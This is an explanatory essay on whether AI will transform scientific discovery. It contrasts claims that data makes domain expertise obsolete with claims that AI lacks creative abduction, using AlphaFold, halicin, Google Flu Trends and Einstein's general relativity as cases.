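# Will AI transform science and invention? Optimists, pessimists and the role of expert evaluators

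## The question and the three positions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks people use intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a text or proving a theorem. Scientists now use these programs in most parts of their work, including searching the literature, writing code and choosing chemicals to test. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Two of its makers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. More than 3.3 million scientists have used AlphaFold's predictions, according to Manyika's *Introductory Notes* (2026), the opening essay of an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science.

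Economists, scientists and AI researchers disagree about how much AI will change science and invention. Some expect data and algorithms to make knowledge of a field unnecessary for making discoveries in it. Others think AI cannot do the creative part of science. A third group expects AI to speed up invention, but mainly where skilled people choose among its suggestions.

### Why ideas differ from goods

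The disagreement matters to economists because a better way of making ideas affects growth differently from a better way of making goods. If a shoe factory buys a machine that lets it make ten percent more shoes with the same workers and leather, its output rises by ten percent and stays at that level.

Ideas differ from physical goods in two ways. Any number of people can use a vaccine formula or a sorting algorithm at once without leaving less for others, whereas a pair of shoes serves one wearer at a time. Economists therefore call ideas non-rival. Researchers also build new ideas from existing ones, so each new idea gives all of them more to work with.

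Three economists, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, put this into a formula that goes back to the growth theorist Paul Romer:

new ideas per year = ω × A × S

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, S the number of scientists, and ω (omega) their research productivity. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, ω × S. If AI doubled ω and nothing else changed, knowledge would grow twice as fast for as long as ω stayed at its new level. Agrawal and colleagues would call a rise in long-run economic growth from 2 to 4 percent a year transformational. In 35 years, an economy growing at 2 percent doubles, and one growing at 4 percent roughly quadruples.

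Under this formula, growth speeds up only if ω rises. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found it falling across a range of fields, so AI would first have to make up for that decline. Still, the distinction between goods and ideas explains much of the gap between growth forecasts. Daron Acemoglu, who expects modest gains, leaves changes to science out of his ten-year estimate, while Chad Jones, who takes much larger gains seriously, focuses on machines that produce ideas.

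### Prediction and judgment

Most of the recent progress comes from deep learning. A deep-learning program is a network of simple computing units arranged in many layers. Each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight. In training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network captures patterns that nobody could have written down as rules.

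Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are deep-learning networks for text. Their developers cut an enormous amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict the next token from the ones before it. To write, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) give an estimate of 13 trillion tokens for the training text of models from early 2024. A person reading 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 164,000 years to read that much. Developers then train the models further by trial and error, rewarding good answers. They have also built models that work through a problem at length before answering.

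Economists say such programs supply *prediction*, which means using data to estimate something unknown, whether or not it lies in the future. Estimating whether a certain molecule will stick to a certain protein is prediction, and so is estimating the shape of a protein that nobody has imaged. Generating something new also counts, because a program that proposes a molecule draws from its estimate of what a successful molecule looks like.

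*Judgment* is deciding which questions, predictions and results matter, are plausible and are worth testing. Agrawal and colleagues use the word more broadly to include weighing ethical aims and the ability to spot analogies and guess at causes, so their "judgment" covers some of what other writers call creativity.

People judge well in a field largely because they have *domain expertise*, the knowledge that comes with training and practice. Some of this knowledge is hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it *tacit knowledge* and remarked that we know more than we can tell. A chemist, for example, may look at a drawing of a molecule and suspect that it is toxic without being able to explain why.

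AI *complements* a skill if it makes the skill more valuable, and *substitutes* for it if it makes the skill less needed. Satellite navigation, for example, substitutes for a taxi driver's memory of the streets. One program can do both to the same person. Software that lists promising genes for a disease substitutes for a biologist's skill at thinking up candidates, but makes her ability to spot bad ones more valuable. Asking whether AI replaces "the expert" therefore tends to be misleading, because an expert has several skills and the answer can differ for each.

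### One drug search in four stages

Agrawal and colleagues divide discovery into four stages: choosing a question, forming an idea, designing candidates and testing them. Their running example is a search for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein and so treats a disease.

The search starts when a team notices that no such molecule exists. Questions can also come from a pattern in a large dataset or an observation that conflicts with accepted theory, and programs can look for both. The team still has to decide whether this protein deserves years of work, given how many people have the disease and how severe it is.

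Next the team needs an idea. In a drug search, the team combines what researchers already know, such as the protein's shape and which drugs work on similar proteins, into a guess about the kind of molecule that might work. The guess defines a *search space*, the set of all candidates that the team could in principle test. The team must also decide what will count as success. In other sciences the idea is more often an explanation. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term *abduction* for inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, and he held that it is the only source of new truths.

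The next step is design, the choice of particular molecules. *Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023), a study of how drug companies respond to genetic data, puts the number of molecules in the chemical space at around 10 to the power of 60, too many to test them all. AI has helped most at this step so far. A program that has learned from earlier molecules can score existing candidates or generate new ones. Chemists reject the proposals that nobody could manufacture, and someone has to choose between a molecule that binds tightly and one that is safer.

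Testing comes last. Chemists make the molecule and measure whether it binds, and if it does, trials in cells, animals and patients follow. Robots can increase the number of tests and software can analyse the results, but many promising candidates fail at this stage. Some AI-assisted searches have progressed well into it. Drug Discovery News, a trade publication, reports that a drug against a target proposed by AI showed a measurable benefit in a randomised trial in 2025 in patients with the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This was a Phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug works, and larger trials are normally required before approval.

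In the model, research productivity is the product of the four stages:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Alpha is the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period, beta is its productivity in forming ideas, gamma is the chance that a test of a proposed design succeeds, and delta is the number of tests one scientist can perform in the period. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, and a factor close to zero keeps the total low even when the others increase.

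Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two of them for design. If an AI program made design instantaneous, development would still take eight years, and the team would finish only a quarter more drugs in the same time, unless the new designs also failed less often and so shortened the testing. A slow step that limits the whole process in this way is called a *bottleneck*.

The stages also look different from field to field, and teams move back and forth between them. In mathematics the question is an unproven conjecture, the idea is a way to attack it, the design is the structure of the proof, and the test is checking that the proof is correct. A computer can check the proof quickly if it is written in a formal language. No computer can do the same for a clinical trial, which is one reason to expect AI's effects to arrive unevenly across fields.

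### Who holds what

The boldest claim about data predates the current technology. In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008), then editor in chief of *Wired*, wrote that with enough data "Correlation is enough". He pointed out that Google ranks web pages by counting links, without a theory of why one page is better than another. He thought science could work the same way, and that its routine of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete. His best example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and found thousands of unknown species without knowing what they looked like.

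Anderson argued against theory and did not write about experts as such, but his argument extends easily to them. If nobody needs to understand the mechanism, people trained to understand mechanisms lose their advantage. Tranchero describes, and argues against, a version of this view in which predictions are a cheap substitute for domain knowledge and newcomers catch up with established firms.

Felin and Holweg, two management scholars, argue that a model trained on past text can restate and recombine what people have written but is "largely backward-looking and imitative". They say human inventors can hold a belief that goes beyond the evidence and then produce the evidence for it, as the Wright brothers did when eminent scientists thought powered flight impossible. Felin and Holweg accept that AI is a powerful aid to research and that future systems may reproduce this kind of reasoning.

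Zahavy (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, reaches a similar conclusion in *LLMs can't jump*. He accepts that machines can do induction (finding patterns in data) and, increasingly, deduction (deriving consequences from premises), but argues that current language models cannot do abduction. His test case is general relativity, which Einstein developed when almost no data required a new theory. He limits the argument to the physical sciences and suggests, as a remedy, programs that can simulate the physical world and intervene in the simulation.

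Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a tool for searching spaces too large for people, with scientists supplying the judgment. Tranchero gives the clearest reason why scientists should matter. Testing is expensive, and many predictions are *false positives*, candidates that look promising but would fail a test. Knowledge of the field lets a company discard some of them before paying for tests. Agrawal and colleagues adopt a working assumption that human judgment will still be needed over a horizon of about ten years, but they do not rule out that AI will acquire it.

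| Position | Held by | What AI does in discovery | Stage most in dispute | What is left for experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise becomes obsolete | Anderson, whose own target is theory | Finds correlations that make hypotheses and models unnecessary | Question and idea | Little |
| AI lacks creativity | Felin and Holweg; Zahavy | Extends known patterns and derives consequences, but does not originate new explanations | Idea | Forming the theories that direct the research |
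| AI pays off with skilled evaluators | Agrawal and colleagues; Tranchero | Searches and ranks huge numbers of candidates | Design, and the choice of what to test | Deciding which candidates to trust |

### Two questions under one label

Calling Anderson an optimist, Felin and Holweg pessimists, and the economists something in between combines the question of how much AI will speed up discovery with the question of whether discovery will still need people. A person can be hopeful about one and gloomy about the other. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. A young biologist who believes him might look forward to the cures but worry about her career.

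Hassabis is hard to place on a single scale for the same reason. He has said that AI might cut drug design time from years to months or even weeks. In February 2026 he also said that AI systems cannot yet invent their own hypotheses, which puts him close to Zahavy on creativity. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) already work as co-scientists but are not built to make discoveries by themselves.

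Opinion is just as divided on whether science will still need people. Manyika describes two contrasting essays in his *Dædalus* issue. Pushmeet Kohli expects the scientist to change from a solver of puzzles into an "architect of questions", while Mario Krenn and Heather Champion ask whether scientific progress requires human understanding at all. A less discussed possibility is that AI takes over much of the work but discovery hardly speeds up. For example, a drug company could hand most of its data analysis to software and still wait just as long for its clinical trials.

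How much AI speeds up science depends on the slowest stage, so the capacity of laboratories and the length of trials would matter even if programs became as inventive as people. Whether science still needs people depends on whether programs can do the judging. A laboratory that produces results twice as fast could employ more experts or fewer, so a speed-up alone doesn't show whether people are still needed.

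## The claim that data makes domain expertise obsolete

The case for doing without experts combines an argument about data with an argument about computing power. No single author makes all of it. In steps, it runs like this:

1. With enough data, correlations are enough to predict, and nobody needs to know why they hold.
2. General methods that use more computation overtake methods with human knowledge built in.
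3. Anyone can obtain and use the resulting predictions.
4. Therefore knowledge of a field loses its value.

Anderson made the claim about correlation, and the computer scientist Rich Sutton made the claim about computation. Tranchero describes the claim about access to dispute the conclusion.

### Prediction without a theory

Anderson overstated his case, and apparently knew it. He credited Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, with saying that all models are wrong "and increasingly you can succeed without them". In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig calls this a silly statement that he never made and disagrees with. When Norvig asked him about the article, Anderson said, "I was going for a reaction." Norvig's actual point was that if a model will be wrong anyway, a computer might as well learn one quickly from data.

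Norvig adds that even the simplest prediction from data depends on a theory. Someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times and sees 513 heads can predict about a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss, but only by assuming that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold does not affect the coin.

The more modest claim that a program can predict well when nobody understands the mechanism still holds. The best example is *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Chemists have no general theory of which molecular structures kill bacteria. The team tested 2,335 compounds, mostly approved drugs, and found that about 5 percent cut the growth of the bacterium *E. coli* by at least 80 percent. They then trained a deep-learning network to estimate, from a molecule's structure alone, the chance that it would do the same.

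Next the network scored a library of 6,111 compounds that other researchers had developed for human diseases. The team tested the 99 highest-scoring new ones, and 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing. Only two of the 63 lowest-scoring compounds did. One of the 51, which the team named halicin, had started out as a possible diabetes treatment. They worked out how it kills bacteria only after the network had flagged it. They then used it to treat infections in mice, including one with a strain resistant to every standard antibiotic. They also ran the network on more than 107 million other molecules, tested 23 and found eight that worked.

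Tranchero describes this as a search that needed no knowledge of chemistry, bacteriology or biology. That fairly describes the scoring, but not the rest of the search. Halicin ranked only 89th on the network's list. Stokes and colleagues singled it out because it was already in preclinical development, looked unlike the molecules in the training data and had low predicted toxicity. A second network estimated the toxicity, but people decided that novelty and safety should count. They also chose the training compounds and designed the mouse experiments.

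Halicin is still a long way from being a medicine. Researchers in Morocco needed 16 micrograms per millilitre to stop a reference strain of *E. coli* (*Halicin*), whereas Stokes and colleagues needed 2 against the strain they used. Most antimicrobials that AI has helped discover remain in preclinical development, according to the review *Combating Antibacterial Resistance*.

### Why large datasets contain meaningless patterns

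Stokes and colleagues checked their predictions in a laboratory. Anyone who treats a correlation as sufficient skips that step. Calude and Longo (2016) use mathematics to explain why this is dangerous in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*.

They start from Ramsey theory, the study of when order becomes unavoidable. The standard example is that any party of six people must include three who have all met one another or three who are all strangers. To see why, pick one guest, Ann. She must have met at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. Suppose she has met Bob, Carla and Dev. If any two of them have met, they and Ann make a trio of acquaintances. If none of them have, Bob, Carla and Dev are a trio of strangers. The same reasoning works, with the roles reversed, if Ann is a stranger to at least three guests.

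A share price's daily movements can be recorded as 1 for each rise and 0 for each fall. The eight-day record 01100110 has no three evenly spaced digits that are the same. A ninth day creates such a pattern whether the price rises or falls: a 0 gives zeros on days 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 gives ones on days 3, 6 and 9. All 512 possible nine-day records contain one. Van der Waerden's theorem extends the result to patterns of any length, and Ramsey's theorem extends it to relations among several variables. Any such pattern an analyst looks for will appear in every large enough dataset, even one generated by coin tosses.

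Calude and Longo then ask how common meaningless patterns are. They call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they call a database random if no program can compress it, because compression works by exploiting regularities. Few strings can be compressed much, because there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. A program can shorten fewer than one string in 1,000 by more than ten bits. The chance that it can shorten a 2,048-bit string by 13.6 percent, about what a good file compressor achieves on ordinary files, is less than one in 10 to the power of 82. Almost all large databases are therefore random in this sense, and Calude and Longo conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

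The mathematics is sound, but it matters less to a working scientist than the conclusion suggests, because the patterns that size guarantees are very small. A string of zeros and ones needs 35 entries before it must contain four equal digits at equal distances, 178 for five and 1,132 for six. If an analyst finds a regularity that runs through hundreds of entries in a record of 1,132, size alone does not explain it.

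The count of databases also gives every possible database equal weight. Scientists collect their data from a world governed by laws, which is why a record of the tides compresses very well. Steady trends and regular cycles are much more common in natural data than in coin tosses, according to *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026). This regularity only partly helps, because two unrelated series that both follow a simple shape are quite likely to match by chance, while two long, complicated ones almost never do.

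Analysts can also use the theorems as a baseline. *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (Pawliuk and Waddell, 2017) analysed the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 questions in 1984. It counted two members as alike if they differed on no more than five votes. In a group that size, at least about 25 percent of all trios must be uniform, meaning that their three pairs are all alike or all unlike. The actual figure was 59 percent. The gap is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove a deeper cause, since a lopsided mix of alike and unlike pairs also raises the figure.

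Calude and Longo want data analysis to enrich the scientific method without replacing it. A dataset with 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs to compare. If none of the variables are related and each pair has a one-in-1,000 chance of looking related, about 500 pairs will. Adding variables produces more of these false matches, while adding observations of the same variables reduces their number because a chance match is less likely to last.

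### How Google Flu Trends failed

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate current flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The official figures, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compile from doctors' visits, usually came out two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that matched best.

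Flu follows a yearly cycle, as do many things unrelated to illness. The engineers had to remove some seasonal search terms by hand, including ones about high school basketball. The remaining terms still tracked both winter and flu, and in 2009 the system missed the H1N1 pandemic, which spread outside the normal season.

Google updated the model that year. But from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data did better. Changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause. In 2011 the company began to suggest additional searches, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. The suggestions probably led more people to search for flu treatments, and the diagnoses may explain a rise in searches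 about how to tell flu from a cold. The model assumed a fixed relation between searching and being ill, which these changes altered.

The search data were still useful when combined with older CDC figures. Google's estimates alone had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, and a projection from the CDC figures had an error of 0.31. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who had analysed the failure, stressed in *Twitter* (2014) that its problems are not inherent to big data. The episode counts against using correlations alone and against leaving a model unchecked as conditions change.

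### The bitter lesson

The claim about computation has a better record. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, bases it on 70 years of AI research. Early chess researchers tried to program in good players' understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, methods built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones in a 1970s competition. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, and now use networks with very little knowledge of this kind built in.

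Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computing. Over the few years of a single project, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and programs designed around human knowledge tend to use it poorly.

The antibiotic search fits this pattern too. Chemists used to describe molecules to computers using hand-picked features. Stokes and colleagues let their network learn its own description, and added some standard chemical features because they had little training data. Four models that used only the older kinds of description ranked halicin between 273rd and 1,987th. The network ranked it 61st without the added features and 89th with them. This is thin evidence for Sutton's view, since it concerns one molecule.

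But Sutton's essay is advice to people who design AI programs. He tells them not to write their own knowledge into the program, which leaves open whether biologists are still useful. Most of his examples also have a quick and easy way to tell success from failure, which most sciences lack. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn who won each game, while a drug company may wait years to learn whether one molecule works. Mathematics is closer to Go, because a computer can check a formal proof, and programs have found proofs without expert guidance. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprinted Sutton's essay and agreed that its insight "keeps winning", but asked which problems it covers.

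Methods that learn from data have improved since then, and in weather forecasting they improved quickly. Calude and Longo had argued that past observations are a poor guide to any system with many interacting parts, such as the weather, because such a system almost never returns to an earlier state. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a network that learned from about 40 years of weather records and beat the leading physics-based forecast on roughly 90 percent of the measures its makers compared. But meteorologists had produced those records by using a physical model to fill in the gaps between measurements.

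### The expertise inside AlphaFold

AlphaFold's makers depended on other people's expertise at almost every step. The system can also seem to show that data can replace knowledge, because it predicts a protein's shape without simulating the physics of folding.

AlphaFold's training data came from laboratories. To find the shape of one protein, specialists fire X-rays at crystals of it or image frozen samples with an electron microscope. This takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). Since the 1970s researchers have solved about 130,000 distinct structures and made them public. At $100,000 each, that is $13 billion worth of experiments. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the structures available at the time, and biologists went on solving new ones at about the same rate after its release.

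The network also relies on an idea from evolutionary biology. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If changes at two positions in the chain tend to occur together, the positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often has to be balanced by a change on the other. Researchers had used this clue since the 1990s. AlphaFold's developers gave the program an alignment for each protein, a table of related sequences set side by side, so that it could detect these paired changes.

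DeepMind also took the problem from biochemistry. Biochemists had established decades earlier that, for many proteins, the sequence determines the final shape, which made predicting the shape from the sequence a sensible goal for a program. Since 1994, researchers in the field had also run a contest every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so the field had an agreed way to measure progress. DeepMind's engineers then built some geometry into the network, such as the rule that the distances between three points must form a possible triangle.

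Sutton would expect the built-in parts to shrink over time, and some did. For AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, DeepMind removed much of the special geometry and reduced the role of the alignments, but it still trained the program on experimental structures. The expertise in the program's design proved easier to do without than the expertise that went into the data.

The choice of goal also explains one criticism of AlphaFold. *A new kind of science* (Hansen and Succi, 2026), in which two physicists revisit Anderson's essay after the 2024 Nobel prizes, denies that AlphaFold has solved the protein folding problem. AlphaFold gives the end point of folding but no insight into how a protein gets there, and they think researchers need the whole path to find useful approaches to neurological diseases. This is a fair criticism of what AlphaFold explains, but it matters little to a chemist who only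 needs the final shape.

Hansen and Succi also propose comparing theories with trained networks by dividing the number of data points a model fits by its number of adjustable parameters. Newton's law of gravitation fits measurements of apples, billiard balls and the Moon with a single constant, so its ratio is huge. Large language models have so many parameters that their ratio can fall below one, and a model with such a low ratio would normally be expected to fit its training data but fail on anything new. The two physicists admit that such models often work anyway, and that nobody has a systematic theory of why. They favour combining machine learning with simulations based on physical understanding.

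### Predictions that anyone can use

Studies of ordinary office work give the best evidence that AI helps people with little expertise. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. Agents with an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour. The newest and least skilled agents resolved about a third more, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks and let some use ChatGPT. Those who did finished about 40 percent faster and wrote better texts, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. Hill and Stein note that recent research often finds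 especially large gains for less experienced workers.

These results support the idea that prediction can make up for a novice's missing knowledge, but they do not show that the knowledge was unnecessary. The support assistant learned from past conversations, and its makers trained it to favour the replies of the company's best agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that it passed those agents' tacit knowledge on to newcomers. The best agents gained little because its suggestions mostly repeated what they already knew.

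Extending the finding from customer support to invention is also risky. Tranchero points out that predictions can be quite accurate in tasks like customer support. Checking a suggestion often costs little in everyday operations, so a firm can try many and keep the ones that work. A drug company can't afford to do that, and in his data the companies without relevant knowledge were more likely to pursue false positives among drug targets.

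*Expert-augmented machine learning* (Efstathios Gennatas and colleagues, 2020) proposes using expert knowledge to improve models, although people have cited it for the view that data makes expertise obsolete. The researchers used intensive-care records to derive 126 rules for predicting which patients would die in hospital, then asked 15 clinicians to judge how risky each rule's group of patients was. The clinicians mostly agreed with the data. Where they disagreed, the researchers found one miscoded variable and one hidden factor that distorted the results. Dropping the rules with the most disagreement made the model more accurate on new patients and let the researchers train it on less data. The clinicians also misjudged some risks, so the method uses the data and the experts to check each other.

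Knowledge of a field may keep its value even if anyone can use the predictions, because experts do more than predict. A chemist's skill at describing molecules by hand for a computer is less useful than it was in 2010, but her judgment about which of 51 active compounds to test on mice may be more useful.

Tranchero raises the possibility that firms will stop investing in knowledge of a field because predictions look like a cheaper substitute. That could also make the predictions worse. AlphaFold learned from structures that specialists had spent decades solving, and the support assistant learned from the company's best agents. A field that stopped training such people would need another source of data. Go programs can generate their own by playing games, but nobody can generate clinical trial results that way.

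## The claim that AI cannot make creative leaps

People who doubt that AI can be creative claim that some discoveries need an idea that is not among the options already listed, and that programs trained on existing data cannot produce such an idea. They accept results like the discovery of halicin, which a neural network picked from an existing library of compounds.

### Three kinds of creativity

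The dispute depends partly on what counts as creative. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*.

*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Biologists knew that bacteria use a system called CRISPR to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, and they wanted a better way to alter genes. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier connected the two by proposing the bacterial system as a gene-editing tool, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

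*Exploratory* creativity works within an accepted set of rules and finds something there that nobody had noticed. Within weeks of Einstein completing general relativity, his theory of gravity, Karl Schwarzschild worked out what its equations imply for the space around a single round mass. He left the equations unchanged, and physicists later realised that his solution describes black holes.

*Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so people can have ideas that made no sense before. Physicists before 1905 assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Einstein dropped that assumption in his theory of special relativity, which predicts that moving clocks run slow.

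Most of the argument about AI concerns transformational creativity, although it is hard to separate from other kinds. Schwarzschild, for example, only solved Einstein's equations, but his solution changed how physicists understood general relativity.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy uses a different vocabulary, taken from Peirce. Peirce described an inference as having a rule, a case and a result, any two of which can be used to guess the third.

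| Inference | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white (rule). These beans are from this bag (case). | These beans are white (result). |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag (case). These beans are white (result). | All the beans in this bag are white (rule). |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white (rule). These beans are white (result). | These beans are from this bag (case). |

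Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. With induction, the next bean out of the bag might be black, and with abduction, the white beans on the table might have come from somewhere else.

Abduction of this simple sort is common. A doctor does it when she sees a rash and suspects measles, using a rule she learned from a textbook. Programs can do it too, and Felin and Holweg accept that AI has beaten highly trained doctors at diagnosing some illnesses. Abduction is harder when no known rule explains the result and somebody has to invent one. Zahavy's definition includes both kinds, but his argument about machines depends on the harder one.

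### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg argue that a language model's beliefs match its data, because it learns which statements are probable from the text it has seen. An inventor's belief can differ from the available data, and they call this gap a *data-belief asymmetry*. The belief comes with a theory about causes, which the inventor uses to decide what to try. If new knowledge starts with such beliefs, a system whose beliefs only follow existing data cannot originate it.

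Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In the late nineteenth century, the evidence suggested it was unlikely to work. The scientist Joseph LeConte argued in 1888 that no flying animal weighs more than about fifty pounds, and that engineers were unlikely to do better than nature. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot of the time, died after a crash in 1896. A language model trained on the expert writing of 1900 would probably have rated a flying machine very unlikely.

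The Wright brothers believed that flight was possible if they could solve lift, propulsion and steering. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they expected from published tables, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wing shapes. Their belief led them to collect measurements that no one else had, and they flew in December 1903.

Felin and Holweg also compare how people and models learn language. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or some 36.5 million by the age of five. The training text of a large model from early 2024 was roughly 350,000 times larger. The comparison is loose because children also see, touch and move around, but it suggests that people learn from much less text, which would help in a young field where there is little to read.

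The flight example is weakened by the mixed evidence available in 1900. Lilienthal had made around 2,000 successful glides before his death, and anyone who gave those glides more weight than the opinions of eminent scientists had good reason to be hopeful. The Wrights may have been better than the experts at judging which data mattered, and nothing in Felin and Holweg's argument rules out a program that reasons about causes doing the same.

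Holding an unpopular belief is also easier than turning it into a discovery or invention. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, was as sure as the Wright brothers that people could fly, and he had a large grant from the War Department, but his machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before they succeeded. Inventors of perpetual motion machines have ignored the data for centuries without success. A program can generate any number of claims that contradict accepted opinion, but someone or something still has to pick the few worth testing.

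The other objection is that models now run experiments. Felin and Holweg wrote in 2024 about programs that predict text. Developers have since connected such programs to tools, so they can propose a hypothesis, test it and revise it in a loop. Such a program can, at least in principle, do what the Wrights did with their wind tunnel. Its training on old text affects where it starts but does not prevent it from collecting new data.

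### A theory that nobody's measurements required

Set out as premises, Zahavy's argument about general relativity goes as follows:

1. A program that learns by induction improves by reducing the error in its predictions.
2. When Einstein began to look for a new theory of gravity in 1907, Newton's had almost no error left to reduce.
3. Induction therefore gave no reason to replace Newton's theory.
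4. Deduction works out the consequences of axioms and cannot supply the axioms.
5. Einstein found his axioms by abduction, and did it by imagining physical experiences.
6. Language models learn from text and have no physical experience to imagine with, so they cannot take this step.

The measurements support the second premise well. Newton's theory requires that the mass that makes an object heavy equals the mass that makes it hard to push, and experiments had confirmed this to one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a program looking for the most compact explanation might also have proposed an extra planet. That adds only one small item to the theory, while curved space complicates the theory before simplifying it.

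He relies on a thought experiment for the fifth premise. A physicist stands in a closed box that a rocket is accelerating through empty space. When she lets go of a wooden ball and a lead ball together, the floor reaches both at the same moment. She could not tell this apart from standing on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are the same thing. Physicists call this the *equivalence principle*, and Einstein called it the happiest thought of his life. He also said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking.

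Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity, given Einstein's starting assumptions. It might even do better than Einstein on some steps. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but discarded them, because they wrongly thought the equations would not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake delayed the theory by about two years. Programs can systematically check which assumption is at fault. A program might also have spotted that Newton's theory conflicted with the newer physics of electricity and light.

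This last concession damages the argument. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, so by 1905 two well-supported theories contradicted each other. That contradiction is a kind of error, though it does not appear in any table of planetary positions. The first three premises describe a program that fits curves to orbits, and they apply less to a model that has read the physics of its day and is rewarded for finding inconsistencies in an argument. Einstein also had a measurement to explain from the start. Mercury's anomalous orbit did not give him the equivalence principle, but he told a friend in a letter of December 1907 that he hoped to explain it.

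Zahavy's own example of abduction raises a different problem for the sixth premise. The example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the hidden rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. He says the solver has to make an abductive leap because there are too few examples for induction and no instructions for deduction. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model that reasons at length before answering, solved about three-quarters of a held-out set of these puzzles. If ARC-AGI tests abduction, language models can do some of it.

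Zahavy answers that the puzzles leave out physical imagination, which he considers essential for inventing new physics. He may be right, but his evidence is mainly one physicist's description of his own mind. A language model can describe the accelerating box and what happens to the balls without having felt anything. It is still unknown whether a model could have thought of the box, and calling models "structurally incapable" of the leap assumes that it couldn't.

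There is better evidence for the more limited claim that good predictions do not automatically lead to good theories. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model a large number of simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws, and tested whether it had found the law of gravity. According to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article on Einstein-style breakthroughs in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the model produced different laws for different systems, all of them wrong. Zahavy cites the same line of work. The model had far more data than Newton did, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result. But it was a specialised predictor of orbits, and the experiment does not show that a language model that has learned to reason about physics would fail in the same way.

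The remedy that Zahavy proposes requires a simulation in which a program can cut the cable of the imaginary lift and see what happens. He prefers systems such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates a world that responds to a user's actions, to software that generates video. Video software can show an apple falling simply because apples in its training videos usually fall.

### Answering questions and asking them

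Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, focuses more on what developers train models to do than on how models reason. His 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* replies to Amodei's prediction of a century's progress in five to ten years. Wolf instead expects "a country of yes-men on servers."

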